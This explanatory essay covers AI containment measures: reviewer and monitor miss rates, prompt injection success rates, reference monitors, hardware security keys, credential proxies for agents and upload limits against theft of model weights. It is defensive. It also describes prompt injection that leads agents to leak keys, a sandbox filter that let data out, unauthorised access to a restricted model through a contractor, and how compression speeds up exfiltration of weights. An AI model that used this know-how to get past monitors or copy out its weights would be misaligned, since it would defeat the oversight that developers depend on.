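# Removing human judgment from security-critical decisions in AI containment

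## What it means for a safety measure not to depend on anyone noticing

AI containment means limiting what an AI system can affect outside the environment it runs in. It matters most for AI agents, which are models that can use tools to read files, run programs, send messages and make payments, often over hundreds of steps without a person watching. An agent can do harm by making a mistake, by carrying out its task in a way nobody intended, or by following instructions that an attacker has planted in a web page or document it reads (prompt injection). Theft of the model is another danger, because anyone who copies its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, can run it without the developer's restrictions.

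Some safeguards against these events work only if a person or a model recognises the problem when it arises. These judgment-dependent measures include having a user approve each risky command, or having a second model monitor the first and raise an alarm. With a structural measure, the way the system is built blocks the event, whether or not anyone notices the attempt. For example, an agent on a computer with no network connection cannot send a file to a stranger, even if its reasons for sending it seem good.

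Factories use some safety measures that depend on a worker noticing a danger and others that don't. A warning sign on a revolving drum that can crush an arm protects a worker who reads it and still remembers it at the end of a shift. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), in its *General Requirements* for machines, also requires an interlock between the drum's enclosure and its drive, so that the drum cannot revolve unless the guard is in place, even if a worker forgets the danger and opens it. The *Hierarchy of Controls*, guidance from the US institute for workplace safety research (NIOSH), ranks such engineering controls above training and protective gear because they work "without significant human interaction". *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) gives a similar example from nuclear engineering, where a reactor's control rods drop under gravity when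 active control fails.

### Why repeated judgment fails

Suppose a reviewer misses a dangerous request with probability p. The reviewer then catches all of n dangerous requests with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one miss is

1 − (1 − p)^n

A reviewer who misses 2% of dangerous requests has about a 64% chance of missing at least one in 50, and about a 98% chance of missing at least one in 200. Some reviewers in current use miss far more than 2%. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, an engineering report of May 2026, says that the model that screens the company's coding agent's actions before they run misses about 17% of "overeager" ones. At that rate, the chance of at least one miss passes 50% by the fourth such action.

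Only dangerous requests count towards n, and in ordinary work they may be rare. An attacker can send as many as they like.

The formula assumes that p stays constant and that misses are independent, so a miss on one request doesn't change the chance of a miss on the next. Published results allow a rough check. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's own figures for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.5, which the company has since replaced. The reviewer here is the model itself, which has to recognise a planted instruction and ignore it.

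| Attempts | Attacks that succeeded | Formula with p = 4.7% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| 100 | 63.0% | 99% |

The measured figures climb steeply but stay below the formula's values, probably because some targets are easy and others nearly impossible, so repeated attempts on the same target tend to have the same result. For example, if attempts never succeed on half of all targets and succeed 4% of the time on the other half, the average success rate is 2%, but the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts on a randomly chosen target is about 44% instead of 64%. The expected number of successes is n × p in either case, but they are concentrated on the easier targets.

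A better reviewer does help. Anthropic reports that on another test Claude Opus 4.7 let through about 0.1% of single attacks, and 5–6% after 100 adaptive attempts. A reviewer this reliable may be enough for a risk where an occasional failure is tolerable.

The value of p rarely stays constant, because people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rarer. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% when the share of searches that contained a target fell from 50% to 1%. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) reports the same effect in experts. Over nine months, the researchers added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Radiologists missed a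 much higher percentage of the cancers there than when they searched for the same cancers in a set where cancer was common.

It is uncertain how far this effect applies to someone reading an agent's commands. These studies all concern images, and the effect also depends on feedback. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks, such as spotting road hazards, where the effect appeared only when searchers learned how well they were doing. Still, a test in which half the requests are dangerous will probably overstate the performance of a reviewer who sees one dangerous request in a thousand at work. People who approve request after request also pay less attention to each, a pattern called approval fatigue.

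Attackers also push p up, because they choose what the reviewer sees. Narisetty and colleagues describe how Nasr and colleagues tested twelve published defences that try to recognise or resist malicious text. For most of the defences, the published attack success rates were near zero, but those rates came from attacks fixed in advance. When attackers knew the defence and adapted to it, they succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve.

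### Mechanisms that check every access

Parameterized queries protect databases from SQL injection without anyone having to recognize an attack. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field for ordinary data, such as a name, and the database runs it. With a parameterized query, the program fixes the structure of the query before it inserts the user's text, so the database cannot read that text as a command. Narisetty and colleagues note that this solved the problem after better recognition of malicious input had not. Plain language has no grammar that would let a model separate data from instructions in this way, and they conclude that enforcement for AI agents has to sit outside the model.

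The theory of such enforcement dates back at least to the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) reports the work of an expert panel that assumed a malicious user with a legitimate account and the freedom to write programs. The panel had little faith in testing a system by hiring teams to attack it. Such teams can find flaws, but if they find none, the system's security is still unknown.

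The panel proposed building systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks each attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. Anderson set three requirements for it. The monitor must be tamper-proof, and it must run on every access. It must also be small enough for people to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know whether it works correctly and always runs.

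Anderson used the HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, to show how an ordinary system falls short. A hardware register kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the memory check suspended, so some accesses went unchecked. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor did not solve the problem, because its 200,000–300,000 instructions were too many to verify.

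*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out eight principles for designing protection mechanisms. One of them, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. It restates one of Anderson's requirements and extends it to start-up, recovery and maintenance. Complete mediation is easy to lose in practice. Many defences for AI agents check only the tools on a declared list, so if the agent can reach the network some other way, the check never runs. *Kairos* (2026) observes that complete mediation in such defences is an assumption about the deployment rather than a property of the mechanism.

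Least privilege means giving every program and user only the access that the job requires, which limits the damage from an error. An administrator can work out what access a payroll program needs. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can act as almost any program, so there is no single job from which to derive its permissions. For now, providers advise users to switch tools on only as needed, so the user has to decide what access each task requires.

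A system with fail-safe defaults refuses any access that nobody has expressly permitted. Saltzer and Schroeder argue for this design on the grounds that its mistakes are more likely to be noticed. An error in a list of permissions tends to shut out somebody who should have access, and that person soon complains. If the system relies on a list of prohibitions instead, an error tends to let in somebody who should be kept out, and normal use may never reveal it.

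A system can also control access without looking up names on a list. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a "capability" as an unforgeable ticket that lets whoever presents it use the object it names. In AI, "capability" usually means what a model can do, so *access capability* is the clearer term. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (Odersky, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents. The agent writes its actions as code in a restricted programming language, and the code needs an access capability, which it cannot create for itself, to read a file or use the network. Before a program runs, the compiler, which translates the code into runnable form, rejects it if it breaks the rules. The agent receives confidential documents inside a wrapper and can have them compared or summarised only by functions that hold no access capabilities and so cannot send the contents anywhere.

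That guarantee holds only if the parts that enforce it, together called the trusted base, work correctly. Odersky and colleagues list theirs as the compiler, the library of access capabilities, the software that runs the checked code and, if a user adds one, a local model that processes confidential text. They exclude the main model from the trusted base and treat it as a possible attacker, along with all the code it writes and all the outside content it reads. The guarantee does not depend on the main model behaving well, so a more capable or less honest model does not weaken it unless that model can find a flaw in the trusted base.

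### How structural measures fail

A design or configuration error in a structural measure leaves every use it affects unprotected at once, usually without any sign, whereas a tired reviewer who misses one request may still catch the next. Saltzer and Schroeder explain that such errors go unnoticed because normal use does not include attempts at improper access. They therefore recommended small, simple mechanisms and line-by-line inspection. Moon and Varshney cite a flaw that went undiscovered for nearly a decade in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system beneath many sandboxes (environments that restrict which files, networks and programs the software inside can reach).

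Suppose a reviewer misses each attack with probability p, and a mechanism has probability q of containing a flaw that attackers know how to use. Assume that every attack on the mechanism succeeds if the flaw exists and that none does otherwise. The chance of at least one success against the mechanism is then q, however many attempts there are, while the reviewer's chance of at least one miss approaches 1 as attempts increase. Over n attempts, however, the expected number of successes is n × q for the mechanism and n × p for the reviewer, so the mechanism is better on that measure only if q is smaller than p. The mechanism has its largest advantage where a single success would be a disaster, as with the theft of a frontier model's weights (a frontier model is one of the most capable at the time). Where harms are small and add up, a badly checked mechanism can be worse than a careful reviewer.

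A configuration error can be harder to notice than a bug. Anthropic ran its desktop agent Claude Cowork in a sealed virtual machine, a simulated computer, with a filter that let data out only to approved addresses. An outside party reported that data could still leave through one of those addresses. The sandbox had worked as designed, but the filter checked where a request was going and not on whose behalf it was made. Anthropic narrowed the filter to requests that carry the session's own credential. The company now treats approving an address as allowing everything that software can do there. It also noted that the standard isolation software had held and that the part it had built itself had failed.

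### Three questions for any structural measure

Saltzer and Schroeder warned that mechanisms that are logically impossible to defeat can create false confidence in the system around them. To guard against that, we can ask which event a measure blocks, what assumptions it relies on, and which decisions it leaves to people, whether the measure is a revolving drum, a login key or an AI chip.

A safety measure often blocks only some of the ways harm can happen. The interlock stops the drum from turning while its guard is open, but it doesn't prevent a fall from the platform beside it. Cowork's original filter blocked data sent to unapproved addresses, but not every form of data theft. Anderson said explicitly that the reference monitor did not cover identifying users, physically securing the machine or protecting its communication lines.

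The assumptions include the trusted base and facts about the deployment that no proof can establish. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026), which proves theorems about defences for agents, lists seven conditions that the running system must meet. One is that attackers cannot write to trusted sources. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders breaks this condition, and whoever connects the calendar may not know that the proof depends on the condition.

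People still decide who writes the rule, who configures it and who can override it. Overrides deserve the most suspicion. *Interlocks as machine safety devices*, an article in the metalworking trade publication The Fabricator, cites a safety publication that credits interlocks with "maximum protection" but lists "defeatability" among their drawbacks. One feature of the best engineering controls, according to NIOSH, is that users cannot modify or interfere with them. Some systems deliberately require a human decision. Saltzer and Schroeder use the term "prescript" for a rule that somebody must follow before access, which creates an occasion to ask whether the access is needed. They also recommend two keys held by different people where feasible, so that a single deception is not enough. If one person can lift the block by clicking a button, the formula for repeated misses applies to that person,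 and an attacker can target them directly, for instance by phishing, without attacking the mechanism.

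## Hardware security keys at Google, Cloudflare and OpenAI

Phishing uses fake messages and web pages to trick people into handing over passwords or installing harmful software. Many organisations train staff to recognise the fakes, which is a judgment-dependent measure. A hardware security key, a small device that plugs into a computer or taps against a phone, is a structural measure. It takes part in each login and gives a fake site nothing that works on the real one.

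### What training achieves

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues) reports a randomised trial at UC San Diego Health, a large hospital organisation. The trial covered 19,789 employees and ten simulated phishing campaigns over eight months of 2023. Each employee received one fake email a month and failed if they clicked its link.

The hospital randomly assigned employees to five groups of about 3,950. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw only an error page. In the other four, a click opened a training page. The page was either static or interactive, and it gave either general advice or advice about the email the employee had just fallen for.

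On average, trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. The choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients fell for a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% fell for one about the vacation policy. By the end of the eight months, 56% of employees had clicked at least once.

Across all the emails, about 12.7% of recipients clicked. At that rate, the formula for repeated misses gives a 66% chance of at least one click in eight emails. The measured 56% is lower, probably because some employees are much harder to fool than others. Reducing the click rate from 13% to 11% would only lower the chance of at least one click in eight emails from 67% to 61%. An attacker can also write to a hundred employees at once and may need only one of them to click.

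The trial tested training as employers usually deliver it. Employees completed only 24% of the training sessions, and more than half of the sessions ended within ten seconds. People who had completed an interactive session were 19% less likely to fail later, although they may have been more careful to begin with. The hospital's compulsory annual security course made no measurable difference either. Employees who had just taken it failed about as often as those who had last taken it more than a year before.

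These figures probably overstate how often a real campaign would succeed, because people who click don't always go on to give up a password, and the hospital had set its mail filters to let the test messages through. Neither point affects the comparison between trained and untrained staff. That comparison also agrees with a 15-month study of 14,000 employees, cited by Ho and colleagues, in which Lain and colleagues found no benefit from training and some signs of harm. Studies that found large benefits mostly used laboratory volunteers, who spent minutes on the material.

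UC San Diego's *Cybersecurity Training Programs Don’t Prevent Employees from Falling for Phishing Scams* advises employers to spend on two technical measures instead of training: two-factor authentication, which asks for something besides a password, and password managers that work only on the correct domain. These managers check the web address so the user doesn't have to. But a user who trusts a fake page can still look up the password and type it in by hand. A security key prevents this because the user never sees its secret.

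### How a login with a security key works

The device uses pairs of linked numbers. The private key in each pair makes digital signatures, and the public key lets anyone check those signatures but not make them.

1. **Enrolment.** The user, who has already proved their identity to the site in some other way, registers the device. The device creates a new key pair for that site and hands over the public key. The private key stays inside the device.
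2. **Challenge.** At the next login, the site sends the browser a long random number that it will accept only once.
3. **Address.** The browser adds the web address of the page that is asking for the login. It takes this address from its own connection, so neither the user nor the page can change it.
4. **Signature.** The user touches the device. The device finds the private key for that site and signs the challenge and the address together.
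5. **Check.** The site verifies the signature with the public key it has on file. It also checks that the challenge is the one it just sent and that the address is its own.

In simplified form, the device computes

s = Sign(k, H(d), t, H(c, a))

where k is the private key, d is the domain for which the device created k, t records that somebody touched the device, c is the challenge and a is the address that the browser reports. H is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. If an attacker changes d, t, c or a afterwards, the signature no longer matches.

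This property, called origin binding, ties a login credential to one web address, so the credential produces no usable response for any other.

Suppose a lookalike page fools a user completely, and the user types in a password and touches the security key when asked. The fake page's address must still differ from the real one, even if only by a character. The browser lets a page request credentials only for its own domain, so it refuses a request for the real site's credential, and the security key has no credential for the fake domain. If the user enrols the security key with the fake site, it creates a new key pair, and the real site has never seen that public key. Relaying a genuine challenge from the real site doesn't help the attacker either, because any signature would cover the fake address.

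One-time codes from a phone app or text message lack this protection. The six digits are the same wherever the user types them, so an attacker can collect a code through a fake page and use it on the real site before it expires.

This argument holds even if the user is inattentive, but the browser must report the site's address truthfully, so malware that controls the browser breaks the guarantee. The device must also keep its private key secret, the site must carry out every check, and the attacker must not control the real address. Some proposals for verifying the location of AI chips also rely on private keys sealed in hardware, but there the hardware's owner may be the attacker.

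### Evidence from Google and Cloudflare

Google's staff logged in with passwords and one-time codes until early 2017, when the company began requiring security keys. In July 2018 Google told the security news site KrebsOnSecurity (2018) that none of its more than 85,000 employees had been successfully phished on their work accounts since the change. A spokesperson made the slightly narrower claim that there had been "no reported or confirmed account takeovers".

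That is Google's own statement, with no control group and no figure for takeovers before the change, and it can't include takeovers that nobody detected. Still, no takeovers among 85,000 people in about a year and a half means none in roughly 127,000 employee-years. If takeovers are independent of one another, the usual 95% upper limit on the rate is 3 divided by 127,000, or about one takeover a year for every 42,000 employees. Google has many determined attackers, so a rate that low would be surprising if its staff still depended on spotting fakes.

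Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, published a more detailed case (Cloudflare, 2022). On 20 July 2022, at least 76 of its employees received text messages within one minute that linked to a copy of the company's login page. The attacker had registered the page's address less than 40 minutes earlier, so Cloudflare's monitoring for lookalike addresses had not yet found it.

Three Cloudflare employees typed their passwords into a phishing page, which immediately passed them to the attacker. The page then asked for a one-time code, which would have completed the login at many companies. Cloudflare requires hardware security keys instead of such codes. Its logs record attempts to log in with the correct passwords, which failed because the attacker could not meet this requirement.

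Three of the 76 employees, about 4%, gave up their passwords, even though the company trains every employee to report anything suspicious. Staff began reporting the messages about a minute after the first ones arrived, and the security team had reset the three stolen passwords 48 minutes after the attack began. Even that may be too slow against a page that relays passwords in real time, so the key requirement mattered most before the response was complete.

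People still had to identify the affected accounts, end active sessions, scan the three employees' devices and have the fake page taken down. The page was also designed to make visitors download software that would have let the attacker control their computers. Origin binding does not protect against that, but no employee reached that step. Cloudflare believes the security software on its computers would have blocked the installation.

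A very similar attack compromised the communications company Twilio at around the same time. The comparison is only suggestive, because Cloudflare did not report how Twilio's staff logged in. Cloudflare also has a commercial interest, since it sells some of the products that it credits with stopping the attack. Even so, its logs record a real attacker who had correct passwords but could not get past the key, which is evidence that Google's count of zero does not provide. Cloudflare also reported that, like Google, it had seen no successful phishing since it introduced keys.

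### Ways around the key

A key protects an account only if the site has no easier way in. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Introduces Advanced Account Security* (2026) points out that many services let users add a key but still accept a password alone. An attacker with the password can then log in without the key.

In April 2026, OpenAI introduced a setting for personal ChatGPT accounts that removes this fallback. OpenAI's *Introducing Advanced Account Security* (2026) describes the setting as an option for people at higher risk, such as journalists and dissidents, and for anyone else who wants the strongest protection available. It disables passwords and login codes sent by email or text message, so users log in with security keys or passkeys instead. A passkey uses the same kind of signature as a security key, but it can also be stored on a phone or in a password manager that copies it between the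 user's devices.

Attackers can also try to get in through account recovery. They may be able to request a reset if they control the victim's email account or phone number, or they may persuade a support worker to grant one. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security disables recovery by email and text message. Support staff cannot reset the password, remove the setting or add a login method, so an attacker cannot get in by persuading them.

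Users who lose their devices must use recovery keys, which are codes they saved when they turned the setting on. According to OpenAI's help page *Advanced Account Security*, each code works once, and the account unlocks only 48 hours after the user enters a code. Someone who loses every device and every code may lose the account permanently.

Recovery keys are codes that a person can read and type, so they aren't bound to a site's origin, and someone could enter one on a fake page. The 48-hour wait gives the owner time to discover the problem, but the account's safety then depends on somebody noticing.

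Enrolment is another weak point. Each later login proves only that the same device is being used, not that the right person enrolled it. A site therefore needs at least as strong a check for adding a new key as for logging in. Attackers appear to have adapted to this. The FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind the standards for security keys and passkeys, links to a Security Boulevard article headlined "Attackers Can’t Steal Passkeys, So They’re Enrolling Their Own".

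The key also protects an account only at login. The site then gives the browser a session token so the user doesn't have to log in again for every page. On many sites, anyone who copies the token can use the account until it expires. OpenAI's setting shortens sessions, which limits the damage from a stolen token even if nobody notices the theft. It also emails users about each login and lets them end sessions they don't recognise, but this helps only users who read the email.

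The account's owner can turn Advanced Account Security off, which brings back password login and recovery by email. OpenAI may first ask the owner to log in with a key or passkey.

### OpenAI's requirement for Trusted Access for Cyber

Advanced Account Security is optional for ordinary users but required for individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber. This OpenAI programme, now also called Daybreak, gives vetted security professionals access to models that refuse fewer requests. In an example from OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026), the standard model refuses to build a demonstration of a published software flaw, but the same model with trusted access complies. Someone who took over a member's account would get the same help.

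From 1 June 2026, OpenAI required individuals who used its most permissive models to use Advanced Account Security, for which a software passkey was enough. From 1 September, individual members had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to the standard level of model access, as Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* reported. Yubico (2026), which makes the keys that OpenAI offers at a discount, announced the start of the requirement on that date. OpenAI gave existing individual members until 1 October to comply.

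The stricter rule adds protection against copying. An attacker who takes over a cloud account may obtain any passkey that synchronises through it. OpenAI accepts only certified devices with a private key that cannot leave the hardware, and when a user registers one, OpenAI checks signed information from the device about its model. The rule adds little protection against fake sites, because software passkeys already have origin binding.

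The FIDO Alliance expects the rule to make compromised accounts harder and more expensive to create, test and resell. A member who wants to sell access can't send buyers copies of the key, but could still lend the device or run requests on a buyer's behalf.

The rule's effectiveness also depends on when OpenAI asks for the hardware key. Members may keep other passkeys on their accounts, including ones that synchronise. If a synchronised passkey were enough to reach the less restricted models, an attacker could copy it and avoid the hardware key. OpenAI has members choose a particular key to use for Daybreak, which suggests a separate check, but it doesn't explain in its help pages when that check takes place.

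An account that stops meeting the requirements can lose its special access but keeps ordinary ChatGPT, which follows the principle of fail-safe defaults. OpenAI has applied the same principle elsewhere in the programme. Programs that send requests to its models can specify which level of Daybreak access they want. Requests that didn't specify a level used to receive the highest one available to the customer, but starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, they receive the standard safeguards.

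The hardware rule covers only one route into the programme. Individuals can currently apply only for the lower tier, Daybreak Blue. The more permissive tier, Daybreak Red, is for approved organisations, with a few exceptions. The title of Forrester's *OpenAI Makes Hardware Passkeys Mandatory For Its Highest-End Cyber Model*, however, suggests that the rule guards the most powerful model.

| Route | Protection for the login or request | Decision about access |
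|---|---|---|
| Individual, Daybreak Blue | Advanced Account Security and a physical key | OpenAI, after an identity check |
| Organisation, Daybreak Blue or Red | Separate security requirements | OpenAI, after checks on the organisation |
| Software run by an approved organisation | A secret API key; for GPT-6 Cyber, also a list of permitted network addresses | OpenAI approves the organisation, whose owner then enables each project |

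In spring 2026, OpenAI let organisations attest that their own login systems resisted phishing, as an alternative to Advanced Account Security. This relies on each organisation to report accurately, because OpenAI may have no way to tell if one employee's account still accepts a password alone.

### Decisions that remain with people

The key helps ensure that the person who logs in is the one OpenAI approved. OpenAI still has to decide whom to approve. According to Biometric Update, it vets individuals using a government ID check and other signals, such as the condition of the applicant's device. For organisations, OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* describes a check on the business, followed by OpenAI's own assessment of whether the organisation is eligible and suitable.

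This vetting has already failed once because of a technical fault in OpenAI's verification process. OpenAI removed access from the affected individual accounts and invited their owners to reapply. Hardware keys could not have prevented the error, because they protect an account whether or not it was correctly approved.

Approved users may also misuse the model. OpenAI wrote in May 2026 that wider access would require more confidence about who is using a model, which systems they are targeting and whether they have permission. A secure login helps confirm only the user's identity. A security researcher who tests a client's server and a criminal who attacks it may send identical requests. OpenAI relies on automated classifiers and monitoring to recognise misuse, and both can miss it.

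The unauthorised use of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had made available only to selected companies, illustrates the difference between protecting an account and controlling the person who holds it. The Next Web reported that Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and withheld it from general release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported, citing documents and an anonymous source, that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement.

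The group had used the model regularly since then, though not for cybersecurity, according to Arab News' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a vendor's environment and had no evidence that the access had spread beyond that environment or affected its core systems.

Fortune (2026), also drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, wrote that one member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and the group got in partly through this person's access. If that is right, a hardware key would probably not have stopped them. It would have blocked an outsider with a stolen password, but a contractor's employee with a valid login can touch their own key.

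Other structural measures might have helped. Under least privilege, a contractor's account could access the model only if the contractor's job required it. Anthropic could also have required a second person's approval, as some developers do for access to model weights. With these measures, someone would still have to decide what each job requires and which requests to approve.

### Credentials for AI agents

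AI agents need credentials too, for example to read a user's email or update a company's database. They can't easily use a hardware key as a person does, because the key requires a touch and an agent may send hundreds of requests overnight. Developers often instead give the agent an API key, a secret string that identifies a customer or project to a service.

An ordinary API key has no origin binding. Like a one-time code, it works for whoever holds it, but it usually lasts much longer. A service can add other restrictions. OpenAI, for instance, accepts requests to GPT-6 Cyber only from network addresses on an approved list, so a stolen key is of little use from any other address.

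If the agent can read its API key, a prompt injection can make the agent send the key to an attacker. Developers can instruct the model to keep the key secret, but then the key's safety depends on the model recognising every trick. They can instead keep the key out of the agent's reach by storing it outside the sandbox, in a separate program called a proxy that handles all of the agent's connections.

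1. The agent sends a request that contains no credential.
2. The proxy checks whether the destination is on an approved list.
3. If it is, the proxy adds the credential for that one service and forwards the request.
4. The proxy returns the service's reply to the agent.

The proxy provides something close to origin binding, because it never sends one service's credential to another. The agent can use the account without receiving the API key, so a prompt injection that asks for the key fails even if it completely deceives the model.

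This holds only if the agent has no other route to the network and cannot read the proxy's memory or files. The service must not repeat the secret in its replies. The account also must not have permission to create new credentials, or the agent might receive a fresh secret in an ordinary reply, which is another form of the enrolment problem.

The proxy should also reject requests that carry someone else's credential, because they could send data to another customer's account at an approved service. Claude Cowork's filter has rejected such requests since Anthropic fixed it.

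A proxy prevents theft of the credential but not misuse of the account. An agent that follows a planted instruction can still ask to delete a file or email a confidential document, and the proxy will attach a valid credential to the request. Whoever sets up the agent can reduce the harm by choosing narrow permissions and an early expiry date, but this requires predicting what the agent will need.

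If an agent uses its owner's credential, its requests can look the same as the owner's, so the service receiving them may not know that an agent is involved. The FIDO Alliance is working on how phones authenticate AI agents, and OpenAI recently joined the Alliance to help shape that work. Speakers at the Authenticate 2026 conference named biometric binding and liveness checks among the key tools for agents, according to a report the Alliance links to. These checks can help establish that a real person is behind an agent, but not that the agent is doing what the person wanted.

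In one possible design, a person would use a security key to sign a permission with limits such as an amount of money, a named shop and an expiry date. The agent would present this permission to the shop, which could refuse any purchase outside the limits. A prompt injection could then waste at most the permitted amount. The person would still have to read each permission before signing it, and most security keys have no screen to show what the signature covers. Approval fatigue is likely if agents ask for permissions many times a day.

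## Limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights

A company cannot disable a stolen copy of a model's weights by cancelling logins or closing accounts. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes how a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work. They could access Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic was able to contain the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it because nobody had taken the weights.

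*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, explains that to run a stolen model, a thief needs only computing power, which costs little per answer, and the model's basic structure, which the thief may be able to infer from the weights. RAND counts at least one case, and possibly two, in which a leading model leaked irretrievably.

Someone who steals a model's weights also escapes any safeguard that runs outside the model. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and the invitation-only Mythos 5 had identical weights, but Fable 5 had broader filters that block dangerous requests. Anyone who copied the weights from a Fable 5 server would therefore have obtained the same model as Mythos 5.

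Unlike a password or a design document, which fits in an email, the weights of a frontier model take up terabytes (a terabyte is 1,000 gigabytes). The machines that hold them mostly send out text, which is small. A developer can therefore limit egress, the data leaving a protected environment, to a rate that is enough for text but makes copying the weights slow.

Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* that if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes, whatever method they used. RAND's study identified 38 ways to attack weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security company Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the study. An egress limit applies to every attack that ends with a transfer over the network, including ones nobody has thought of yet.

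### How long a theft would take

If M is the size of the weights, c is how many times smaller the thief can make them by compression, and R is the most data that can leave in a day, the transfer takes at least

T = M / (c × R)

days. As an illustration, 2 terabytes of weights behind a limit of 10 gigabytes a day take 200 days to leave. Compressed fourfold, they take 50 days.

Fourfold compression is a modest assumption, since developers already compress some models that much to run them more cheaply. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera et al., 2026) estimates that a thief could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss, which would cut some thefts from months to days. The main tests used models far smaller than frontier models, so the upper figure is uncertain.

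The delay gives the developer time to notice the theft. Brown and colleagues calculate the thief's chance of finishing undetected as (1 − p)^T, where p is the developer's chance of detecting the theft on any given day and T is the number of days the theft takes. A reviewer's chance of catching every dangerous request has the same form, but here it is the attacker who must succeed every time. The table assumes a 2% daily chance of detection, chosen only for illustration.

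| Compression | Data to move | Days at 10 GB a day | Chance of finishing undetected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 GB | 200 | 2% |
| 4 times | 500 GB | 50 | 36% |
| 16 times | 125 GB | 12.5 | 78% |
| 100 times | 20 GB | 2 | 96% |

In practice, p depends on how the thief behaves. A thief who uses a tenth of the allowance needs ten times as long but is harder to detect. A very slow theft may not be worthwhile, because part of a model is worth much less than all of it and the developer may have released a better model before the copy is complete.

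### Services that send out terabytes of text

A limit of 10 gigabytes a day would be far too low for a popular chatbot. Brown and colleagues assume that an average user receives ten pages of text a day, or about 30 kilobytes. For 100 million users, that comes to 3 terabytes a day, which is more than the weights in the example. The limit would have to be higher than that to allow for busy days. If it were 4 terabytes, a thief could use the spare terabyte each day to remove the weights in two days, or in 12 hours after fourfold compression, without delaying any answers. Images, voice and video would make the problem worse.

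The developer can respond by shrinking the legitimate traffic. Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* proposes an inner data centre that holds the weights and an outer one that deals with users. Both run a weaker model whose theft the developer could tolerate. The inner data centre sends only the information needed to correct the weaker model's predictions, so predictable words take up almost no space. Users' prompts don't count towards the limit because they travel inwards, and the model's private reasoning can stay inside.

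Redwood Research thinks a hundredfold reduction, from 3 terabytes to 30 gigabytes a day, is plausible but is very unsure. With a limit of 40 gigabytes, the spare capacity would again be 10 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take 200 days, or 50 with fourfold compression. Rinberg and colleagues achieved roughly a tenfold reduction on real chatbot conversations without losing any text. With that reduction and a proportionally higher limit, the same theft would take 20 days, or 5 with compression.

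Rinberg and colleagues also tested a channel that carries much less data. A small model drafted an answer and wrote ten yes-or-no questions about it, a larger model answered them using only ten bits, and the small model revised its draft. Among problems that the small model had got wrong and a larger one could solve, this fixed 23–72% in most of the easier tests and 7–38% in the harder ones. But the method is a long way from replacing a normal chatbot. The larger model had access to the correct answer while it replied, and much of the improvement also appeared when the small model answered its own questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, the small model fixed 7.9% with help and 6.5% without it.

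A stricter design would limit the total data that leaves the machines over a model's lifetime. If that total were smaller than the compressed weights, theft over the network would be impossible, not just slow. Redwood Research starts from a rule of thumb that developers train a model on about 20 tokens (word fragments) per parameter (one of the numbers that make up the weights). By that rule, a model with a trillion parameters would need 20 trillion training tokens. At two bytes per parameter, its weights would take up 2 terabytes.

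If users receive the same number of tokens over the model's lifetime, the answers total 250 gigabytes (an eighth of the weights) at Redwood Research's optimistic 0.1 bits per token, or nearly 4 terabytes (about twice the weights) at the roughly 1.5 bits per token that Rinberg and colleagues' results imply. A thief who could compress the weights 16 times would need to send only 125 gigabytes, which would fit within either total. A popular model may also produce many times more text. Redwood Research put the chance that upload limits could cheaply rule out theft over the network at about 25%, and the chance that they would be a useful defence even without a guarantee at about 60%.

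### Where to put the limit

A single limit for a whole company is weak because one compromised machine can use all the spare capacity. Suppose the 3 terabytes of daily text leave through 3,000 servers, each sending about a gigabyte. Under the company-wide limit of 4 terabytes, a thief who controls one server can take the weights in two days. If each server has its own limit of 2 gigabytes a day, the same thief needs 1,000 days, or 250 if the weights are compressed fourfold.

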